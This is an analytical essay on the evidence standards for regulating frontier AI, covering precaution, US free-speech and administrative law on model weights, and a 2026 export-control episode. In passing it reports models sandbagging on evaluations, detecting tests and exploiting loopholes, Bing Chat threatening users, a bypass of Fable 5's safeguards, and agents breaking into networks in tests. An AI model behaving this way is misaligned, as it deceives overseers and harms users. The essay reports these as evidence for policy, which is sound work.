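Sunstein rejects the demand for certainty before regulating. He accepts that a low risk may justify regulation and that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes two narrower principles. The first is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. For example, delaying an open release for six months of testing deprives the public of six months of benefits but lets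 the regulator keep the power to refuse the release. The second is that special precautions against the worst outcomes make sense when a catastrophe is possible.

The demonstrated-harm standard has much the same fault that Sunstein finds in strong precaution. Under this standard, the losses from restricting a model count as a reason to hold back until someone proves that restriction is justified, while the losses from not restricting it count as speculation. Sunstein's objection is therefore a good reason to reject strong versions of both standards and to weigh the probability of harm against the losses from restriction.

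### How long it would take to notice a change

Incidents are still excellent evidence about some harms. To find out whether a new model has doubled the rate of a harm, officials need to watch for about as long as ten cases would normally take to occur. If they raise the alarm at 16 cases, and cases occur independently, they will catch a true doubling about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when the rate has not changed.

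| Harm | Normal number a year | Time to expect ten |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fake images reported to Britain's Report Remove service | About 400 | 9 days |
| Biological attacks of any size | 0.7 | 14 years |
| A catastrophe with a 1% yearly chance | 0.01 | 1,000 years |

Regulators can learn from incidents when harms are frequent, limited in size and visible, as fraud, fake images of classmates and ordinary ransomware mostly are. A regulator who waits for evidence about these harms will get it fairly soon, and although people suffer in the meantime, no single case is a catastrophe.

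Espionage may be frequent, but it is too well hidden for counts of known cases to be reliable. Officials can learn from hundreds of ransomware cases how gangs use models, but those cases are a poor guide to the chance of an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country. An engineered pandemic is rare, has no obvious limit on its size, and might look like a natural outbreak. For harms like these, regulators have to rely on tests, near misses and analysis of each step that could lead to them, because the first conclusive incident could be the catastrophe they wanted to prevent.

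## Whether any evidence short of a catastrophe could meet the demand

Someone who asks for evidence before a restriction should be able to say what evidence would be enough. That is easy for harms that happen every week, such as fake sexual images, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the answer depends on which version of the demand they are making.

### What each version would accept

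If only a catastrophe counts as evidence, a demand for observed harm cannot be met before the first one happens. Transformer made this point in 2024 about calls for "evidence-based" policy, noting that ideally nobody will ever have such evidence. Some sceptics apply much the same standard without asking for victims. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence and add that "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Taken literally, their objection would also rule out estimates based on tests and near misses.

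A person can soften the demand by accepting a smaller harm of the same kind, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that injures ten people. This still requires someone to get hurt, and it provides evidence before a catastrophe only if the smaller attack happens first.

A controlled study could in principle satisfy someone who requires measured uplift, but nobody can run the most relevant one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers who studied help with real weapons might break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the results might also help an attacker. Researchers therefore study harmless stand-ins instead.

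Either side can then reject an unwelcome result. If the model helps, a sceptic can say that a real pathogen is harder to work with. If it doesn't, a worried official can say that a real attacker would have more time and a newer model. Trials take so long that the official will usually be right about the newer model. The two sides could avoid some of this by agreeing on the stand-in before anyone sees the results. The Cambridge researchers registered their main outcome in advance, but that doesn't bind the people who cite them.

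A reasoned threat model can be enough today for someone who accepts it as evidence, but people may still dispute how much evidence each step needs. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an official thinks a model has an independent 80% chance of getting an attacker through each one. The chance of getting through all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An official who insists on 95% confidence in every step would reject this threat model, although most people would want to act on a 41% chance that a model opens a route to mass casualties. It makes more sense to set a threshold for the probability that the whole chain succeeds, and to lower it when the harm would be worse.

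### Why the evidence is incomplete

Evidence can meet either of these milder demands only if somebody looks for it and publishes it. Casper and colleagues argue that this often doesn't happen.

Developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, because an opposing lawyer can use internal documents in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault might later implicate the company.

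*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that developers should bear the burden of proof, partly because they have the relevant information. This reasoning comes from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in New Zealand's case over French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to shift the burden to the party creating a threat of irreversible damage, since that party may hold most of the facts about the threat.

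What researchers choose to study can also bias the evidence. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers overwhelmingly emphasised performance over ethics and users' rights. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, adds that only 2% of them mentioned any negative potential of the technology. But these papers all predate ChatGPT, and government institutes and non-profits now test models specifically for dangerous capabilities, so the bias is probably smaller now.

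Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose 15 goals, all of them process rules:

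| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| A public body | A government institute that studies risks and evaluates models |
| Records that developers must produce | Registration of models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing used; shutdown procedures |
| Outside scrutiny of those records | Publication in redacted form; comparison with other developers' records in court |
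| Other sources of information | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

The outside scrutiny is meant to stop the records from becoming a formality. If a court could compare one developer's risk assessment with its rivals', a careless assessment would put that developer at legal risk.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully met nine of the goals, while the United States and Britain had each met only one, by setting up an institute. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the US have since begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

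Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring registration "practically negligible". That seems right for registration, but an independent assessment of a frontier model takes substantial work. Open-weight developers would also struggle to meet the monitoring goal because they can't see most use of their models. Casper and colleagues answer the worry that reporting rules will lead to bans by arguing that lawmakers would then be acting on evidence, which is what advocates of waiting asked for.

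The two camps largely agree that governments should help to produce evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues treat disagreement among experts as a reason for policymakers to get evidence faster. They write that policy "should accelerate evidence generation", according to Beckwith's *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). Many of them had also called for strong evidence of a risk before any "highly committal" policy, in a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised.

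### Tobacco and the ozone layer

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. They present three quotations as a quiz. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965: "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The others are from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on global warming and from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047.

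The three do sound alike, but that doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong. People who resisted false alarms presumably said much the same thing.

A more serious weakness of the tobacco comparison is that smoking was already killing people. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that it caused lung cancer in men. Even someone who required observed harm had enough evidence to act, but the industry kept asking for more. The comparison is therefore a good warning about people who never say how much evidence would be enough, but a poor guide to dangers that nobody can yet observe.

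The comparison fits some present-day AI harms better. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who dismissed policy on AI discrimination because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of a problem. Unless someone specifies how much evidence counts as massive, no study can settle whether the demand has been met.

S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." "Always" is too strong, because a demand for proof delays whoever has to supply it. When drug regulators demand proof that a medicine works, the delay falls on the company that wants to sell it.

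Hiscott points out that the comparison is also limited because some leaders of AI companies emphasise the dangers themselves. She adds that a cynic might see this as a way to persuade regulators that only those companies can solve the problem.

The ozone layer is a closer match. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who note that early studies of ozone loss and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Regulators acted on what was essentially a threat model, although chemists could test much of it in a laboratory.

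But advocates of waiting can use this example too. The early ban covered a use that manufacturers could replace fairly easily. Governments did not agree on the treaty that led to a worldwide phase-out until 1987, after scientists had found the ozone hole.

### The evidence dilemma

Even a government that works hard to collect evidence may have to decide before it has enough. The *International AI Safety Report* called this the "evidence dilemma" in 2025. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to limit the damage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, quotes the dilemma in setting out its foundations.

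Bengio and colleagues keep the dilemma in the 2026 edition and add that early action can entrench rules that don't work. They find robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the evidence still comes from modelling, controlled studies and theory. They also think testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often detect tests and exploit loopholes in them. They make no policy recommendations, which may be why Casper and Bommasani could both be in the writing group.

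Of the two mistakes in the dilemma, acting too late is harder to undo, because a government can repeal a useless testing rule but nobody can recall published weights. This favours acting early when the measure is temporary and imposes little burden, but it is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban.

Critics of waiting can also underestimate how much evidence will arrive without a disaster. In December 2024 the Center for AI Policy wrote that existing warning signs were "about as strong as we are likely to get before the first catastrophe". Within about two years, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's hardened network in all 12 of its runs. Neither was a catastrophe, and both were much better evidence of cybersecurity risk than anything regulators had in 2024.

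### Results that should reassure a critic

People who fear AI models should also be able to say what would change their minds, but some of them demand evidence that nobody could provide. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* would keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects, including any existential threat, are "fully understood". But Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid even specific harmful behaviours. Developers therefore couldn't meet this demand, just as regulators couldn't produce observed harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

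A worried official also can't treat every result as a reason to worry. If a positive trial would make the danger seem more likely, a null result has to make it seem less likely. How much less depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose an official sees a 20% chance that a model doubles a novice's odds of success and an 80% chance that it makes no difference, and the trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates that the model doubles the odds:

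| Power of the trial | After a null result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (as in the Cambridge trial) | 14% | 64% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 95% | 1% | 83% |

The Cambridge trial should therefore have reassured this official slightly, and a much larger trial with the same result should have reassured them a lot. In both cases the reassurance applies mainly to the models tested, so an official can reasonably drop a restriction on those models and still ask for tests of a more capable successor.

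The possibility that a model is underperforming is harder to address. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. An official who could always blame a reassuring score on sandbagging would never have to accept one. But testers can partly check for sandbagging by retraining a copy of the model to do as well as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

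A reasonable critic might drop their objection to an open-weight release if a retrained copy of the model failed a set of agreed tests. If the tests left doubt, the critic might ask for a trial with both novices and trained biologists, and accept the release if the whole confidence interval fell below a stated limit. The trial would be slow and expensive, but a developer could pass it.

### Naming the finding in advance

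Both sides can guard against shifting standards of evidence by saying in advance which findings would change their minds. If-then commitments are the best-known attempt to do this. Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to reliably prevent even a determined person from getting that advice, and to protect the model's weights from terrorists.

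A closed developer might manage this, but for an open-weight developer it amounts to a ban on release, because users can remove the safeguards. The two sides therefore have to agree on what evidence should trigger a restriction and what that restriction should be.

Many developers have published thresholds of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some of the thresholds had real consequences that year:

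- OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability and switched on the matching safeguards. It called this a precaution, because it lacked "definitive evidence".
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Its tests hadn't shown that the model had reached the threshold, but it couldn't rule out that further testing would.
- Google DeepMind added safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

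OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own models without the proof of harm that advocates of waiting would require of a government. Their decisions are weaker support for restricting open-weight models, because filters on a closed model probably affect few legitimate users, and the developer can remove the filters later.

Companies also write these thresholds themselves and leave room for judgement. Wallace and colleagues describe OpenAI's "High" level as involving "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which could mean a gain of 20% or 200%. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

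Even a precise threshold needs someone to judge whether a model has crossed it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US regulators, notes that AI has no single body positioned to form an expert consensus. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* suggests that policymakers help build that consensus, with the international safety report as a starting point.

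Sceptics have been less specific than developers. Casado wants governments to understand the marginal risk before they act, but doesn't say how large it would have to be. In their 2024 article, Bommasani and others asked for a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Their request has the right form, but Casper and colleagues complain that it is too vague for anyone to know when it has been achieved.

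Transformer challenged advocates of evidence-based regulation to name concrete triggers, and questioned the motives of those who refuse. Questioning their motives is a little unfair to people who don't know which test to trust. Still, no prominent advocate of waiting seems to have named a specific result and then changed position when it arrived. Washington's shift after Mythos was a response to new capabilities, not one that officials had committed to beforehand.

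The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed about the Cambridge trial came closer, because they stated how much a strong result in a later trial would raise their estimate of the risk.

Advocates of waiting and their critics could make a similar joint statement about policy. They would agree on a trial, using a stand-in task, to estimate how many times more likely novices are to succeed with a model's help. The advocates would promise to support compulsory testing if the lower limit of the estimate is at least 1.5, and the critics would promise to stop asking for it if the upper limit is below 1.5. If the interval includes 1.5, neither side would have to change its position, and they would pay for a larger trial. The agreement would lapse after a year, because the models will have changed by then.

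Lawmakers would also have to decide the consequences before they knew the result, because legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed a threshold, as Transformer warned.

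## What US courts and statutes require before a restriction

Even if lawmakers agree on what should trigger a restriction on a model, the restriction must still hold up in court. US law has no single rule for how much evidence that requires. The evidence needed depends on who imposes the restriction, which legal power they use, and whether the restriction burdens speech.

The two attempts to ban TikTok show that a restriction's legal basis can determine whether it survives in court. In August 2020 President Trump used an emergency-powers law to prohibit transactions with the app's Chinese owner, and federal courts blocked the prohibitions because they went beyond what that law allowed. In 2024 Congress passed a statute that effectively banned the app unless its owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) without requiring proof that China had ever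 obtained American users' data from the company.

To compare the routes for AI, suppose the government bans publishing the weights of any model that can take over a hardened simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. Some closed models have already done this in AISI's tests. Suppose also that no open-weight model has done so and that nobody has recorded any harm from one.

### A statute that burdens no protected right

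A restriction on AI models would be most likely to survive a court challenge if Congress enacted it and it burdened no constitutional right. Courts would then apply the rational-basis test, upholding the law if it could rationally serve a legitimate purpose. To overturn it, challengers would have to rule out every reason that could conceivably support it, including reasons Congress never mentioned.

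In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable-television rules, the Supreme Court wrote that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". AISI's results are far more than Congress would need under this standard, so the ban would almost certainly stand, and it might well stand without any test results.

The Constitution therefore doesn't impose the demonstrated-harm standard on ordinary legislation. People who want that standard have to persuade Congress to adopt it or persuade a court that the ban burdens a protected right, the most promising being freedom of speech.

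### Whether model weights are speech

No court seems to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. The closest cases are about computer code.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him in 1999. It held that his source code, the form of a program that people can read, was expressive because cryptographers use it to explain ideas and check one another's work. The panel did not rule on object code, the form that machines run. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although people still cite *Bernstein* for the slogan "code is speech".

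The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) by treating all source code as protected, but it held that the government could regulate what code does if the regulation passed a moderately demanding test. A year later, the Second Circuit applied that test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* and upheld a restriction on a program for unlocking DVDs. The restriction targeted what the program could make a computer do, which the court did not consider speech.

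The most important recent ruling is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. A publisher of gun files argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. The court said it doesn't protect purely functional code, because otherwise laws against spreading ransomware would be suspect. To decide whether code is protected, judges must look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. The publisher lost because its complaint lacked enough detail about its files for the court to assess these factors.

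Under this ruling, whoever claims that code is speech must first show that the restricted use is expressive, and only then must the government justify the restriction. In August 2026 the publisher asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, claiming that the appeals courts now disagree (Defense Distributed, 2026). The justices told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026). If they take the case, their decision could also largely settle the legal status of model weights.

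Weights would probably have a weak claim to First Amendment protection under the Third Circuit's approach. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer can't understand billions of numbers by reading them. People publish weights mainly so machines can run them, so weights are more like object code than source code. Researchers do study weights, as they study other scientific data, but he thinks this is a secondary use. The technical report and training code that a developer publishes with the weights would have a much stronger claim.

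The best opposing arguments concern a model's output. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including an AI model. He also compares a developer's choices of training data, goals and guardrails to an editor's choices about what to print. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, points out that Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution" that its employees write, which makes it easier to see the model as conveying a message from the company.

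A ban on the file affects what people can do with the model, even though these arguments don't make the file itself speech. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because it consists of object code. He responds that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That response is weaker for a hospital that has to run a model on its own machines, or for anyone whose preferred model is only available as a download.

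A judge could also avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed that it did and upheld the law. The Court also noted that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Moonshot therefore could not bring a First Amendment claim over weights it publishes from Beijing, but Americans who wanted to download them might be able to.

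### What the First Amendment makes the government prove

If a ban on weights does burden speech, the amount of proof depends on why the government is restricting it.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law burdens no protected right | Nothing, unless challengers rule out every conceivable reason for the law |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content | The law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
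| Strict scrutiny | The law targets speech because of its content | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

The best-known statement about evidence under intermediate scrutiny comes from *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994). Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations, fearing that many stations would otherwise lose their audience and close. Justice Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will reduce them in a direct and material way.

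Kennedy was discussing anticipated harms as well as past ones, so he meant something different from the "real and demonstrated harms" in the technology companies' July 2026 letter, though the wording is similar. In the same opinion, he told courts to defer substantially to Congress's predictions, because legislators often have to forecast events without complete evidence. The Court sent the case back for more fact-finding and upheld the law in 1997. Under *Turner*, a harm could therefore be real enough before it had fully happened, if the forecast was well supported.

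Under strict scrutiny, the government needs much stronger evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. California relied on psychological studies but admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors. The studies found correlations with small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. The Court held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof wasn't enough.

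*Brown* also contains a marginal-risk argument. One of California's experts had found similar effects from cartoons, which the state had no plans to restrict. The Court took this as a sign that California was singling out video games without good reason. A developer could make the same argument against a ban on open weights that exempted equally capable closed models. The government could reply that a closed developer can withdraw its model.

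Courts require less evidence of harm when national security is involved. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach a Kurdish organisation how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government had designated the organisation as terrorist, and the Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help. The Court did not require proof that such training had ever contributed to an attack, and it gave weight to the government's judgement that support for peaceful activities can free up resources for violent ones. But the decision covered only help coordinated with terrorist groups, so it is an imperfect precedent for restricting the publication of a file to everybody.

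In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court in effect accepted a reasoned threat model in place of demonstrated harm. The company argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because it had better ways to get information. The justices answered that the government needed only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. They had evidence that TikTok collected sensitive data, that Chinese law let the state demand it, and that China had spent years building datasets about Americans, but they had no case of China obtaining data through TikTok. The Court relied only on the public record, although the government had also submitted classified evidence.

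The hypothetical ban would probably face intermediate scrutiny, as the law in *Corley* did, because it is triggered by what a model can do to a computer network. A ban triggered by a model's answers to virology questions would be more vulnerable, because *Holder* treated a law that forbade passing on specialised knowledge as regulating content. A limit based on the computing used in training would avoid this problem, but it would restrict harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. No court has ruled on any of these thresholds.

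Under intermediate scrutiny, a court would probably uphold the ban if Congress first compiled a good evidentiary record. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of what an open model of equal ability could do, and Anthropic's reports are evidence that criminals already use models to break into companies. This evidence supports the main steps of the threat model about as well as the evidence in the TikTok case supported the threat alleged there.

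The government would have the most trouble showing that the ban reduces the harm. An American ban might achieve very little if anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model. The Supreme Court said in the TikTok case that the government need not address every part of a problem at once. A law can therefore leave some dangers alone, but a court could still find that this ban does nothing useful. Exemptions for security firms and researchers would help the government with the other half of the test, because the ban would then burden less speech.

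The ban would be very hard to defend under strict scrutiny, since researchers haven't measured how much such a model helps human attackers. It could still survive. Before the TikTok case reached the Supreme Court, the D.C. Circuit (2024) assumed that strict scrutiny applied to the law and upheld it.

A licensing rule might be harder to defend than a ban. Under the rule-out standard, a developer would have to show that its model is safe to get permission to release it. If weights are speech, that looks like a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, and courts are especially suspicious of those. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, held that the censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* used that reasoning against encryption licences. Content-neutral permit schemes can be exempt from these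 requirements, so it would again matter whether the rule's trigger depends on content.

Even prior restraints don't always require proof that harm has already occurred. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the article had not yet caused any harm. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the judge's order was correct.

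Disclosure rules need much less evidence. In March 2026 a federal court considered a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judge treated the required disclosure as compelled commercial speech and concluded that the law probably didn't violate the First Amendment. But Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state disclosure rules may still face First Amendment problems, and describe California as an early test case.

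### When an agency imposes the restriction

An agency can act only under a statute, and no current federal statute seems to give an agency general power to decide which model weights developers may publish. An agency that imposed the hypothetical ban under an older law would have to argue that the law's general wording authorizes the ban.

It has become harder for an agency to rely on its own reading of an unclear statute. For 40 years courts accepted such a reading if it was reasonable, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They also expect clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of vast economic or political importance. Courts would probably strike down the ban on these grounds, however good the agency's evidence.

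*Loper Bright* changed much less about how courts review facts. An agency's decision must not be "arbitrary and capricious", which means the agency has to consider the relevant evidence and explain how its decision follows from it. After regulators dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that they couldn't justify the decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". An AI agency would likewise have to explain why uncertainty justified a ban rather than, say, six months of testing.

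Some statutes also require "substantial evidence", which courts define as enough evidence for a reasonable mind to accept a conclusion. This is a lower standard than proof that the conclusion is more likely true than not. Judges defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, including optimistic ones. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume, for licensing purposes, that permanently buried waste would release no radiation.

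If Congress passed a new law letting an agency block the release of dangerous AI models, the evidence required would depend heavily on a few words in the law, as two cases about toxic substances show.

*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) concerned lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency act against fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The D.C. Circuit rejected manufacturers' argument that this required proof of actual harm, because a person can be in danger without ever being injured. It added that a small risk of great harm can endanger the public as much as a large risk of small harm. Congress endorsed the result in 1977, when it rewrote the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

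In the benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA had little evidence about harm at 10 parts per million, but assumed that no level was safe. Four justices read the statute as requiring OSHA to show that the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

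The Supreme Court plurality in the 1980 benzene case did not require OSHA to prove harm with certainty or wait for deaths. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. It also let the agency use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA then estimated the risk in numbers and imposed the same benzene limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. The delay at least produced better evidence, because scientists could study workers who had already been exposed, but a similar delay might not produce better evidence about the risk of an engineered pandemic.

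The two readings could lead to different decisions about the model in the earlier example, which probably adds no risk but has a 20% chance of adding one percentage point to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. The expected increase is 0.2 percentage points a year, or one catastrophe every 500 years. Under *Ethyl*, a small chance of a vast harm could be enough to justify a restriction. Under the benzene test, a developer would argue that the agency thinks the model is probably harmless. The agency could reply that an expected increase of one catastrophe every 500 years is a significant risk. The benzene opinion doesn't clearly settle this, because the justices were thinking of the risk to a single worker.

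The hypothetical ban would probably survive under a statute worded like the one in *Ethyl*. It might also survive the benzene test, because AISI's results make it fairly easy to argue that the cyber risk is significant. An equivalent ban based on biological risk would be much harder to defend, given the null result in the Cambridge laboratory trial.

Congress could also write the rule-out standard into law, as it has for medicines. Administrative law would not prevent such a statute, but the First Amendment might if courts hold that model weights are speech.

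### Export controls and the limits of judicial review

Export controls let the government restrict model weights with far less scrutiny of its evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licences for sending sensitive technology abroad. With narrow exceptions, *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts the department's work under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its sections on judicial review, so nobody can use the APA to challenge a licence requirement as arbitrary or lacking enough evidence.

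*Loper Bright* may not help a challenger either. The decision interpreted one of the APA sections that Congress exempted export controls from, and no court seems to have settled how far its reasoning extends to cases that section doesn't cover.

The exemption also blocks court challenges by people who want stricter rules. When the State and Commerce departments loosened the controls on 3D-printed gun files in 2020, Washington and other states sued. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing either department's decision.

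Companies can still argue that Commerce broke a clear limit in the statute. A Chinese textile manufacturer tried this after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour, but the D.C. Circuit refused to block the restriction in 2022. Judge Katsas described the claim as one about "clear and mandatory legal limits", so a debatable reading of the statute would not be enough. Companies can also bring constitutional claims, as Bernstein did. If Commerce relied on classified information, *15 C.F.R. § 756.3* allows it to show the evidence to the judge but not to the other side.

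Before officials control an emerging technology, the Act requires them to consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would work. This is close to a marginal-risk analysis, but without ordinary judicial review, a developer would struggle to get a court to check how well officials had done it.

Under the hypothetical ban, Commerce would require a licence to release the weights to foreigners. A developer could still give them privately to American customers, but the requirement would effectively ban publishing them online, where anyone could download them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, which the law can treat as an export. That argument is stronger for weights than for use of a closed model over the internet,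 which was at issue in the June 2026 directive against Anthropic.

The main obstacle is that export rules generally don't apply to published technology and software that are freely available to the public. Commerce has respected this exception for AI so far. Its January 2025 rule, the first to control model weights, excluded open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, although another law firm, Pillsbury, wrote a year later that the rule remained legally in effect.

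Commerce could change the exception. In 2020 it decided that certain gun files would stay under export control even if someone posted them online, and it could write a similar rule for weights above a capability threshold. The hypothetical ban would then probably survive any complaint about the quality of the evidence, because hardly any court could hear one. A developer could still challenge the ban under the First Amendment. *Bernstein* and *Junger* were both First Amendment challenges to export controls on code, so a developer would probably ask a judge to decide whether weights are speech.

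## What the US government acted on in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to end foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order took both models off the market. It was the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. In public, officials mostly explained the order by citing a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, rather than an attack carried out with the model.

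### Eighteen days of export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. At worst, bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could give anyone the abilities Anthropic had meant to keep for those partners.

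Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it the day before the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy calls Bessent |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and the company disables both models for everyone |
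| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues to overturn the order |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for all users. Officials had first given the company 90 minutes to pull Fable 5, according to a source familiar with the company quoted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026).

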